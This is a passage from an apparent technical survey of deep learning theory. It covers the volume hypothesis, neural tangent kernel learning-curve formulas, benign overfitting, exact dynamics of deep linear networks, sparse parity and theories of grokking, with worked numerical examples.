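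Gradient descent could select good solutions in these ways, but it may not need to. If most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalize, almost any method of fitting would work. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* gives an early hint of this. It reports training VGG13, an image network, with eleven gradient methods and two other methods, and every trained network generalized far better than a linear model.

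In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights than bad ones. They tested this with a method they call guess-and-check, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and keeps the network only if it classifies every training image correctly. The method is practical only for tiny training sets, because random guessing would match 16 two-way labels once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. They used LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 parameters, and 2 to 32 training images from two classes at a time.

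Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when they compared networks with similar training losses, after normalizing the weights. Without this grouping, SGD would have done much better, as they acknowledge in the slides of a talk.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement between SGD and random search to the starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and random search 82.8%. Weights of that size make the outputs so large that the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as every training image is classified correctly, so SGD stops early. With a standard initialization, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Random search did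 not improve, because rescaling a layer in this kind of network does not change the classes it predicts.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks that random search had found. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, yet further training nearly always raised their test accuracy. Widening the networks helped SGD but made little difference to random search, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Adding layers hurt random search and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged, which they attribute to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful with more data.

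### Theorems on both sides

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that random search can fail where gradient descent succeeds. In a very wide matrix factorization with random weights, the entries of W behave like independent random draws, so knowing some of them gives no information about the others. A random matrix that fits the training data therefore predicts the remaining entries no better than one drawn without looking at the data. In their experiments with rank-one 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, random search deteriorated to this level as width grew, while gradient descent generalized well with linear and tanh units.

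Depth had the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the true table also has rank one, a random product that fits the measurements is probably close to it everywhere. The theorem on depth assumes linear layers, a rank-one target and normalized weights, which may be why its conclusion differs from Peleg and Hein's results on images.

The most recent theorem favours the architecture. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. They choose weights uniformly at random from all settings, within fixed limits, that fit the data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the data, then a random network of width W and depth D has an error of at most about

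wdWD / n,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The large network can copy the small one in a few of its units and switch off the rest. The outgoing weights of the switched-off units can then take any value, so good solutions fill a comparatively large volume. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million parameters.

This does not contradict the theorem on width, because for a fixed number of examples the bound grows with W and eventually rules nothing out. Madhow and Wang also acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic. They chose it to isolate the architecture's contribution.

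### The amount of data may decide

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that experiments against the hypothesis had used very few examples, while a simulation study supporting it had used many more. They tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1.

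Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm because drawing networks at random and checking each one would have taken far too long. The algorithm moves randomly through the possible networks and becomes less likely to revisit combinations of training and test accuracy that have already come up often. The correction needed to make all combinations come up equally often shows how common each one is. In general, SGD's advantage over random sampling shrank as the training set grew. The researchers conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. However, the experiments used at most 600 images, which is 1% of the MNIST training set, and limited each weight to two values, unlike in ordinary networks.

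A solution with a large volume around it does not necessarily generalize well. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the volume of the region around each solution where the training loss stayed low. A network trained on all of MNIST also fits any 1% of it, and generalizes much better than one trained on that 1% alone. But when they computed the loss on only the 1%, the region around the better network was much smaller, which may be why training on so little data never finds it. Adding data shrank the regions around solutions that generalize poorly faster than those around solutions that generalize well.

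Fan and colleagues found exceptions in modular arithmetic, where training sometimes reached solutions with smaller volumes than the alternatives. They also report that a grokking network moves steadily from a flat solution to a sharp one. Han, Adilova and colleagues found the opposite when they measured relative flatness, so the direction of the change depends on the measure.

### No agreed measure of simplicity

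Researchers still do not know which kind of simplicity gradient descent favors in deep networks, if any. The candidates include small norm, wide margin, low rank, low curvature and short description. A passage in Louis's slides states that "there is no consensus on what inductive bias SGD provides" for deep networks. In the small linear example, ordinary gradient descent reaches (1, 2), while a diagonal network gets as close as one likes to (0, 2.5) if its initial weights are small enough, although both models can represent the same functions. Any general measure of simplicity must therefore depend on how the weights produce the function and where they start, as well as on the function itself.

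An explanation based on volume still requires such a measure. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution generalizes depends on the new data, so no one can tell from the training set alone which regions of weight space contain solutions that generalize. They think these solutions occupy large volumes because of a bias towards simple functions.

In the solved linear cases, the theory of implicit regularization provides most of what a single predictor of generalization needs. The training data, the loss, the form of the network, the starting weights and the step size determine the final solution, and the true pattern then determines whether that solution generalizes. The same calculations show when and how sharply the model learns, from the steady halving of error in regression to the late burst of learning in a diagonal network. For deep nonlinear networks, the theory identifies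 kinds of solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. This tendency may influence whether a run generalizes, but the theory has no formula for when test accuracy will rise or how sharply.

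## Exact predictions when the features are fixed

Theorists can calculate a neural network's test error in advance for any target function in one setting, where the network is very wide and its internal features barely change during training. Such a network behaves like a linear model, so the exact results for linear regression have counterparts for it.

### Linearizing a network

Let f(x; w) be the output of a network with weights w for an input x, and let w₀ be the initial weights. As long as the weights stay close to w₀,

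f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f(x; w₀) is the list of slopes of the output, one for each weight. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in w. Training it under squared loss is therefore linear regression, with the slopes as the input features.

The neural tangent kernel compares these slopes for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w).

Suppose the output for a training input x′ is too high by r. A step of gradient descent on that example changes the weights by −ηr∇f(x′; w), which changes the output for another input x by about −ηrK(x, x′). The kernel measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another.

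In most networks the kernel changes as the weights do. For example, the two-weight network from the discussion of flatness outputs abx and has the kernel (a² + b²)xx′. This is 2xx′ at a = b = 1 and about 100xx′ at a = 10 and b = 0.1. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that the kernel of a fully connected network of infinite width stays fixed during training if each layer divides its sums by the square root of its width. The kernel then depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the spread of the initial weights.

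Many hidden units can fit the data together while each stays almost where it started, so the slopes hardly change. If the network adds up the contributions of m hidden units and divides the total by √m, shifting every contribution by 1/√m in the same direction changes the output by m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. With a million units, each needs to shift by only a thousandth. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, calls this near-constancy of the slopes the transition to linearity. It depends on the scaling, since dividing by m instead forces the units to move further and leads to rich training.

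*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a stronger guarantee for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If the network is wide enough and its output starts at zero, its predictions stay as close as desired to those of kernel regression, for every input and throughout training. The same is true of its test error, so a formula for the test error of kernel regression also applies to the network.

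### The learning-curve formula

A kernel and a distribution of inputs determine a set of functions φ₁, φ₂, …, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue L₁, L₂, …. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the eigenfunctions are waves, and low-frequency waves usually have larger eigenvalues than high-frequency ones. Any target function is a sum of these components, v₁φ₁ + v₂φ₂ + …, where vᵢ² is the target's power in component i.

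Let n be the number of training examples, s² the variance of the label noise and d the ridge, which is the strength of an explicit penalty on the size of the learned function. The calculation begins by finding the positive number k that satisfies

n = Σ Lᵢ/(Lᵢ + k) + d/k.

The model then learns, on average, a share

qᵢ = Lᵢ/(Lᵢ + k)

of each component. The expected squared error on new examples, including the noise in their labels, is

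[n/(n − Σqᵢ²)] × [Σ(1 − qᵢ)²vᵢ² + s²].

The second bracket is the noise plus the power that the model fails to learn. The first is a factor of at least 1 that measures how badly the model overfits. It can be called the noise factor because it also multiplies s².

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives this result in different notation, using methods from the physics of disordered materials. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter derivation and traces versions of the formula back to work on Gaussian processes around 2000. Neither derivation is a full proof. The shorter one treats the kernel's features as if they were independent Gaussian variables, an assumption justified by experiments.

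One exact result is that, with no ridge, the learned shares of the components add up to n, the number of training examples, whatever the kernel. Each example adds one to this total, and the kernel only determines how the total is divided among the components, so a kernel that is better at some components must be worse at others. Simon, Dickens and colleagues present this as a sharper form of the no-free-lunch theorem, because it concerns one complete set of components rather than every conceivable target.

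The earlier formula for overparametrized linear regression is also a special case of this one. If p components have equal eigenvalues and there is no ridge, every qᵢ is n/p, and subtracting s² from the expected error gives the earlier formula.

### A worked example

Suppose a kernel has ten strong components with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand weak ones with eigenvalue 0.001, and that there are 50 examples and no ridge. The condition on k is

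50 = 10/(1 + k) + 1/(0.001 + k),

which gives k ≈ 0.024. The model learns 97.7% of each strong component and 4.0% of each weak one. The shares add up to 9.8 for the strong components and 40.2 for the weak ones, or 50 in all.

The table repeats the calculation for other training-set sizes. The last two columns give the error without label noise when a target of total power 1 lies entirely in the strong components or entirely in the weak ones. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.

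| Examples | Share learned, strong | Share learned, weak | Noise factor | Error, strong target | Error, weak target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.730 | 0.003 | 2.15 | 0.16 | 2.13 |
| 50 | 0.977 | 0.040 | 1.29 | 0.0007 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.090 | 1.22 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 0.999 | 0.490 | 2.00 | below 0.0001 | 0.52 |
| 900 | 0.9999 | 0.890 | 9.19 | below 0.0001 | 0.11 |

With 50 examples, the same model generalizes almost perfectly on one target and does worse than predicting zero on the other, although it fits the training data exactly in both cases. On the weak target, training on a small set increases the error, because the model fits weak components as if they were strong ones. Simon, Dickens and colleagues show that the increase starts with the first example for any component whose eigenvalue is below a threshold, about 0.45 here.

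Canatar and colleagues use the term "task-model alignment" for the match between target and kernel, which they measure by the share of the target's power in the first component, the first two together, and so on. If one target has a larger share than another at every point in this sequence, and there is no label noise, its error relative to its total power is lower for every number of examples. The formula also addresses the puzzle of random labels, which have no power in any component and so count entirely as noise. It predicts a failure to generalize for them, whereas true labels on the same photographs may have most of their power in strong components.

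### When fitting noise does little harm

With 50 examples, the noise factor here is only 1.29, so interpolating noisy labels raises the noise term just 29% above its lowest possible value. Most of that increase would occur without interpolation. Ordinary least squares on the ten strong components alone would not fit the noise exactly, but would still raise the noise term by 25%.

The weak components make this possible because each contributes very little to the prediction for a new input, but a thousand of them together can fit the noise at 50 training points. They affect the strong components much as a ridge penalty would. Replacing all thousand with a ridge of 1, the sum of their eigenvalues, changes k only from 0.024 to 0.025.

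Researchers call such harmless interpolation benign overfitting. As Belkin recounts, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) characterized the linear models that exhibit it in terms of their eigenvalues. The noise factor shows roughly what such a condition requires, since it is close to 1 only if Σqᵢ² is much smaller than n. There must therefore be few strong components compared with the number of examples, and the remaining units of learning must be spread thinly over many more weak components than there are examples.

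If the kernel has only 45 weak components instead of a thousand, the model learns 89% of each and the noise factor rises to about 11. With 40, there would be as many components as examples and the noise factor would be infinite. This is the double descent peak. The last rows of the table approach the same peak from the other side, by adding data.

Many kernels do not meet the condition. If the eigenvalues fall as a power law, 1/i^β with β above 1, replacing the sums with integrals gives a noise factor of about β for any large n, so more data never removes the error caused by interpolating noise. Li and colleagues cite several proofs that kernel interpolation of noisy data fails in this way when the number of input dimensions is fixed. On one-dimensional data, interpolating with the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network roughly joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. The noise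 in the two endpoints of each line adds an average of two thirds of s² to the error along it, however close the points are.

Interpolation can succeed when the number of dimensions D grows with the number of training examples n. For a common class of kernels on a sphere, Li and colleagues report that the error can shrink to zero if n grows as a non-integer power of D, but not if the power is an integer. They doubt that kernel regression is the right explanation for benign overfitting in real networks, because a kernel method with a suitable penalty usually does at least as well as one that interpolates.

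### A clock for each component

The formula so far describes the network after training ends. During training, its progress depends on the eigenvalues of the kernel on the training inputs. Jacot and colleagues showed that under gradient descent with very small steps, the remaining error along a component with eigenvalue L shrinks as e^(−Lt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The network therefore learns components with large eigenvalues first.

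Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits, using a network of width 10,000. The first, for a component that is almost constant across images, was 0.0457, and the second was 0.00108. At a learning rate of 1, the error along the first component halves in about 15 steps and the error along the second in about 640. When the researchers trained networks to change their output along the second component only, the widest networks followed the predicted curve most closely. Narrow networks learned faster than predicted, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

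These decay rates describe the fit to the training data. For test error, Simon, Dickens and colleagues use an earlier result that stopping gradient descent at time t gives nearly the same generalization as training to the end with a ridge of d = n/t. Substituting this ridge into the formula gives the test error at each time t.

With a thousand weak components, 50 examples and a target in the strong components, the error without noise is 0.29 at t = 1, 0.019 at t = 10 and 0.0016 at t = 100, and it approaches 0.0007. If the labels have noise of variance 0.25, the total error is 0.31 at t = 10 and 0.32 at the end of training, so stopping early barely reduces it. With the same noise but only 45 weak components, the total error is also 0.31 at t = 10 but rises to 2.8 by the end.

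For eigenvalues that follow a power law, Simon, Dickens and colleagues find two phases, with the change at about t = 1/k, where k is the value without a ridge. In the first phase, training and test error are nearly equal and extra examples make little difference. In the second, the model has already fitted its data, so further training changes little and there is little room for grokking. They use the two phases to explain the deep bootstrap, a 2020 observation that networks trained on different amounts of data have almost the same test error until those with less data have fitted it. Their curves for kernel regression on MNIST had the same shape as those of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

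### How well the formula matches real networks

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula by using kernel regression, with the kernel of a two-layer network, to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks. The target for 0s and 1s had more of its power in the leading components, and the error on that task fell faster as the training set grew. The predicted error curves closely matched the measured ones for both tasks.

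For trained networks, the evidence is good but comes from easy conditions. Simon, Dickens and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on artificial targets and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Measured errors agreed well with the formula, in one experiment even at a width of 20. The researchers did not test large datasets or convolutional networks, partly because of the computation required. They cite work from 2022 in which closely related equations accurately predicted the performance of kernel regression on CIFAR-100 with kernels taken from ResNets, but that work does not test whether a ResNet trains like kernel regression.

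Even a very wide network can deviate from the formula. Canatar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear target with 25 inputs. Its test error matched the formula for small training sets but not for large ones. They attribute the deviation to the network's finite width, which lets random variation in the starting weights affect the error.

Another problem is that the guarantee for wide networks assumes an initial output of zero, which theorists arrange by pairing units whose outputs cancel. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 result for lazy networks with ordinary random starting weights, in which the best achievable error falls only as n^(−3/(D+3)), however smooth the target is. Halving the error takes about 20 times as much data with ten input dimensions, and about 20 billion times as much with a hundred. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that real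 networks do not work as the kernel theory describes.

The formula is also hard to use for forecasting. Statisticians call it an omniscient estimate because it requires full knowledge of the input distribution and the target. In practice, researchers estimate the components from a large labelled sample. For the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, the kernel is a table of 2.5 billion numbers, and finding its eigenvalues can take more computation than training a small network. Some estimators require only the training data. For example, with a positive ridge, the formula implies that training error is (d/nk)² times test error, so test error can be estimated from training error.

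### Tasks that need new features

A fixed kernel can learn only from the features it starts with, and for some simple targets these are nearly useless. One such target is parity, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is even or odd. Because many other components have eigenvalues at least as large, parity gets only a tiny part of the n units of learning. For an odd number of bits D, Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that the error is at least

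(1 − n/2^(D−1))²

for n up to 2^(D−1). This holds for every kernel that treats all directions in the input space alike, including that of any fully connected network. With 31 bits, reducing the error from 1 to 0.25 takes at least 537 million examples, a quarter of all possible strings.

A less extreme limit applies to smooth targets. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the components are polynomials, and there are about D^l/l! of degree l, where D is the number of input dimensions. With 100 dimensions, there are 100 linear components, about 5,000 quadratic ones and about 170,000 cubic ones. The kernel gives all components of the same degree the same eigenvalue, so learning any one of them takes roughly as many examples as there are components of that degree. This holds even for a target as simple as a cubic curve along a single direction, because the kernel treats all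 directions alike.

A network that changes its features can learn which direction matters. In their 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues cite proofs that nonlinear networks learn such targets from fewer examples than kernel methods need. They conclude that linearized networks often make learning look harder than it is. Lazy training may still describe fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The survey also cites recent evidence that language models stay close to linear during fine-tuning.

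The kernel formula has the form a single predictor should have. Given the kernel, the distribution of inputs, the target's components, the noise and the number of examples, it predicts whether a network will generalize. Given the training time as well, it also predicts when. On sharpness, it predicts that learning will be gradual. With ample data, the squared error along each component falls exponentially, which corresponds to a sharpness ratio of about 22, and a target spread over unequal eigenvalues takes longer still. These predictions hold only for lazy training, and the user has to know beforehand that the run will stay lazy.

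## Learning features during training

Feature learning is change in a network's internal representation of its inputs during training. Simon and colleagues note that researchers dispute the exact definition but agree that hidden-unit activations for a given input must at least move away from their initial values. The kernel formula works in lazy training because these activations barely move. They change substantially in rich training, so a method for predicting generalization has to track the features as well as the fit to the data.

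### How output scale moves a network between regimes

The kernel results concern very wide networks, but width is not the only cause of lazy training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number, α. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data, so the gradients that make up the kernel hardly change during training.

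The two-weight network shows this exactly. Call its weights p and q, start both at 1, subtract the initial output and multiply by α, so that the network computes

f(x) = α(pq − 1)x.

If the correct output is x, training must raise pq from 1 to 1 + 1/α. Because the two weights stay equal, the kernel, α²(p² + q²)xx′, grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α. With α = 100 it grows by 1%, so training is lazy. With α = 1 it doubles, and with α = 0.01 it grows to 101 times its starting value.

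Larger initial weights have a similar effect to a larger α. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling every initial weight is equivalent to multiplying α by four, as long as the initial output stays small. Someone who changes the initialization may therefore change the regime without meaning to.

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training could explain why image networks do well. In experiments added in 2019, a widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 61.7% with α set to ten million. A widened ResNet fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. Some of this drop comes from slow optimization, because the lazy networks fitted only 55% to 61% of their training images. A specially designed lazy network cited in the paper reached 77.4%, but older linear methods with fixed features reached more than 82%, so lazy training does not explain the success of these networks.

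### A network whose learning curve has a formula

Theorists can write down the whole learning curve for one kind of rich training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks with two layers of weights.

The solution assumes whitened inputs, meaning that someone has preprocessed them to be uncorrelated and to have equal variance. The correlations between inputs and outputs then split into components, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with some strength s. If the starting weights line up with these components, the network learns each one independently. Let p and q be the sizes of the first-layer and second-layer weights for one component. Gradient descent with small steps gives

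T × (rate of change of p) = q(s − pq),

T × (rate of change of q) = p(s − pq),

where T is a time constant equal to one divided by the learning rate. If p and q start equal, the network's own strength for the component, u = pq, follows

T × (rate of change of u) = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because u is small, fast in the middle, and slow again as u approaches s. The solution is an S-curve. If u starts at a small value a, then

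u(t) = s / [1 + (s/a − 1)e^(−2st/T)].

Setting u to s/2 gives the time to reach half strength, about (T/2s) ln(s/a). Rising from 10% to 90% of full strength takes (T/s) ln 9, or about 2.2T/s, whatever the starting value. The table compares two starting values for a component of strength 1.

| Starting strength a | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Length of climb | 90% time / 10% time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
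| 0.001 | 2.35T | 3.45T | 4.55T | 2.2T | 1.9 |
| 0.000001 | 5.81T | 6.91T | 8.01T | 2.2T | 1.4 |

The smaller start doubles the delay but doesn't change the length of the climb, so the climb looks more sudden only relative to the longer delay before it. At a learning rate of 0.0005, T is 2,000 steps, and the component in the second row reaches half strength after about 13,800 steps and climbs for about 4,400. With a single layer of weights, u would follow s(1 − e^(−t/T)), and every component would start rising immediately and at the same rate. The delay therefore comes from multiplying the layers together.

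This toy model predicts whether, when and how sharply generalization appears. If the training data reflect the true correlations, the component contributes (s − u)² to the test error. The formula then predicts the whole course of that error from only the learning rate, the starting scale and the component strengths computed from the training data. According to the survey *Neural networks* (2023), exact solutions cover both the training error and the generalization error of linear networks.

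With limited data, some components reflect only noise. Suppose the real component has strength 1, a spurious one has strength 0.2, and both start at 0.001. The network learns half of the real component by 3.45T and half of the spurious one by about 13.2T, so test error falls early and rises much later. Stopping training in between would capture most of the signal and almost none of the noise.

Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also approximated linear networks with small random starting weights, and a nonlinear network trained on the same 32 patterns. They caution that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task. In the model, a real component that the network hasn't learned yet adds to both its training error and its test error, so the two fall together. The model can therefore produce a sudden improvement after a long plateau, but not grokking.

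### Hidden progress in sparse parity

Nonlinear networks can also improve suddenly after a long plateau. In the sparse parity task, each input is a string of n bits and the label is the parity of k of them, but the learner isn't told which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. A wrong guess gives no hint of the right answer, even if it contains two of the three correct bits, because the parity of any other set is uncorrelated with the label.

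In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on this task, using inputs of up to 30 bits, of which up to four mattered. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every version of the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials. In nearly all of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped quickly. Each step used new examples, so memorization can't explain the plateau.

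Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that the networks found the right bits by random search. A random search is most likely to succeed on its earliest tries, but in a million trials no run finished much sooner than usual. The finishing time also depended far more on the initial weights than on which examples the network saw. Knowing a network's actual starting weights, and not just the distribution they were drawn from, would therefore help predict when it will finish.

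The initial gradient already contains a little information about which inputs determine the label. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit has 11 inputs, every weight is 1, and the label is the parity of two of the input bits. With a simple loss that rewards agreement with the label, the average gradient has magnitude 0.123 for the weight on each relevant bit and 0.014 for each of the others. One such unit cannot compute parity, but its gradient distinguishes the relevant bits from the rest. This difference shrinks as the number of inputs n and the number of relevant bits k grow, and detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples.

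Training amplifies this small difference, while the error stays near 50% until the relevant weights outweigh the rest. Barak and colleagues could solve the process for an idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums together. Each relevant weight v grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1. For k = 3 and equal weights starting at 1, the rate is v², which gives

v = 1/(1 − t)

in suitable units of time. The weight has only doubled at t = 0.5. It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. They proved that as the number of bits increases, the share of training time that this network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 100%.

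In ordinary networks, the weights moved steadily away from their starting values during the plateau, so measuring the weights can reveal progress that doesn't show in the error. The theory predicts the finishing time less well. In small cases the number of steps grew as a power of n, but the exponent rose as n increased. Barak and colleagues also trained networks with weight decay on fixed, limited sets of examples, and these networks did grok, fitting the training set first and finding the relevant bits later.

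### How many examples feature learning saves

In sparse parity, the label depends on only a few of the input bits. In the single-index model, y = g(w · x), it depends on one direction in the input space, and in multi-index models it can depend on several. Theorists use these tasks to compare networks that learn features with networks whose features stay fixed at initialization.

To learn a polynomial of degree k in D dimensions, a kernel method needs a number of examples that grows as D^k. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) cites results in which two-layer networks that learn features need only a number proportional to D. For a cubic polynomial in 100 dimensions, these networks need some multiple of 100 examples instead of the 170,000 that a kernel method needs.

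The saving depends on the shape of g. When g is purely quadratic, Kumar and colleagues cite about D ln D steps with one example each, ignoring constants, or roughly 460 steps for D = 100. Sparse parity also depends on a single direction, since the sum of the relevant bits determines their parity. But its g zigzags, and the number of steps grows roughly as n^k. A forecast therefore has to account for both the number of relevant directions and how the output varies along them.

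With between D and D^k examples, a network can generalize only if it learns features. A network that starts in the lazy regime begins by fitting the data without learning features, and Kumar and colleagues propose that this causes grokking.

### Grokking as a passage from lazy to rich training

They tested the idea on a target that is half the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. Their network averages the responses of its hidden units and multiplies the average by α. Each unit responds to its own weighted sum h with

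h + (ε/2)h².

The linear part is useless for this target, and ε sets the strength of the useful quadratic part. Training uses plain gradient descent with no weight decay.

Early in training, the network fits its training set mostly with the features it already has, which are mainly linear. Training loss falls while test loss rises. In one run, the weights began to line up with the target direction after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the linear part shrank, and test loss fell. The linear network of Saxe and colleagues has no such first stage, because it cannot fit the training data without also learning the real pattern.

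The delay depends on α and on how well the target matches the starting kernel, which ε sets in this model. Raising α makes the network lazier and lengthens the delay, while a small α removes it because the features change from the start. If α is very large, the network stays lazy throughout training and the final result is poor. A poor match between the target and the kernel also lengthens the delay, but it lowers the final test loss because the network has to learn good features instead of relying on its initial ones.

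The match between a task and the network's starting kernel can be measured before training for any task, given labelled examples and the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues varied this match directly by keeping the inputs fixed and taking the labels from different components of the kernel, ordered from strongest to weakest. The network generalized at once when the target was the first component, grokked when it was the 70th, and never generalized when it was the 100th. Grokking also requires a training set of intermediate size. With too few examples the network can't find the pattern, and with very many its training loss can't fall unless its test loss falls too.

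The account also covers more familiar cases. A two-layer network with 100 hidden units grokked modular addition under plain gradient descent, without weight decay, while its weight norm grew. This is a counterexample to theories that grokking requires weight decay or shrinking weights. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, later found more networks that generalized as their weight norm grew, when trained with penalties other than weight decay. Kumar and colleagues also eliminated grokking on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer by lowering α alone. Earlier researchers had produced the delay on MNIST by enlarging the initial weights, and Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that large weights mattered because they made the network lazy.

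These experiments show convincingly that α and the initial match influence the delay, but Kumar and colleagues say they have no sharp formula for the number of examples or the training time at which grokking occurs. The measured delay also depends on their choice to divide the learning rate by α², which keeps the early speed of training the same for every α. Changing α without adjusting the learning rate would give different step counts.

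They also accept that weight decay may speed up the change of regime by forcing the kernel to move. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) makes a version of this claim in its subtitle, "Weight Decay induces Feature Learning".

### Feature learning as a phase transition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) applies physicists' established theory of phase transitions, which are sudden changes in systems with many parts, to hidden units. The networks are trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise until the distribution of the weights stops changing. One of the target functions is a single-index model with a linear part and a smaller cubic part.

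For each hidden unit, they track the overlap z between its weights and the target direction. The probability of z is proportional to e^(−D·S(z)), where D is the number of input dimensions and S is a smooth function. With few examples, S is lowest at z = 0, so the units are not aligned with the target direction. As examples accumulate, S develops new minima near z = 1 and z = −1, which eventually become as low as the one at zero.

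Multiplying by D makes the change abrupt. With D = 1,000, a difference of 0.01 between two low points makes the lower one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. A slight change in S can reverse the difference and move the typical unit from one point to the other. Physicists call this a first-order transition because the new state is already distinct from the old one at the moment of change, as when water turns to vapour.

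The transition depends on one combination of settings,

I = cn² / (σ⁴DN),

where n is the number of examples, N the number of hidden units, σ² the strength of the noise and c a constant that sets the size of the output weights. For one choice of target, Rubin and colleagues calculate that the transition begins when I reaches about 30.2. Doubling the number of examples multiplies I by four, and doubling the width halves it. A network at I = 10 would therefore need about 1.7 times as many examples to reach the threshold.

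The units do not all switch together. Once some have aligned with the target, they reduce the remaining error, so other units gain less by aligning. Over a range of I, aligned and unaligned units coexist, as droplets do with vapour. The whole network can therefore improve more gradually than any one of its units, just as averaging over many capabilities can smooth out sudden jumps.

This is the only theory in this group that gives a numerical threshold for feature learning in a nonlinear network. The threshold involves the amount of data, the noise and the width, but not training time, because the theory describes the network after training has settled. It can predict whether features will form, and how abruptly they form as data are added, but not at which training step. The calculation also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues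 acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking, though they see the same feature learning in experiments with finite datasets.

Physicists also disagree about whether to call grokking a "first-order transition". *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites work that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass, which involves no phase transition. It argues that a delay followed by a sharp change does not show which kind of transition occurred, if any. It proposes varying the system's size under controlled conditions to test whether the change behaves like a true transition or a smooth crossover. The distinction matters for forecasting because only a true transition can be expected to sharpen in a regular way as the system grows.

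Montanari and Urbani's *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) concerns the separation between the time a network takes to learn and the time it takes to overfit. The linear example with a real and a spurious component also separates these times, in the opposite order from grokking. Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) concerns proofs of how feature emergence scales in networks that grok.

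### Why the results do not extend to ordinary networks

Each of the solved cases relies on knowing the structure of the data. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs and a linear network, Barak and colleagues assume independent random bits, and the single-index results usually assume Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on few directions. This lets a theorist track a few quantities, such as the overlap with the target direction, instead of thousands of weights. Nobody knows which few quantities would suffice for photographs or text.

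Depth is the other obstacle. Most of these networks have one hidden layer, so their features are simple functions of the input. In a deeper network, each layer learns from features that the layers below are still changing, and only deep linear networks have been solved about as completely.

Within these limits, the theories of feature learning predict more than the kernel formula does. For linear networks, they predict whether, when and how sharply generalization appears from the component strengths, the starting scale and the learning rate. For the idealized parity network, they predict the same things from n, k and the starting weights. For grokking in nonlinear networks, the output scale, the initial match with the target and the size of the training set indicate whether a delay is likely and which changes would lengthen it, but no formula gives the step at which the delay ends or how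 steeply generalization then improves.

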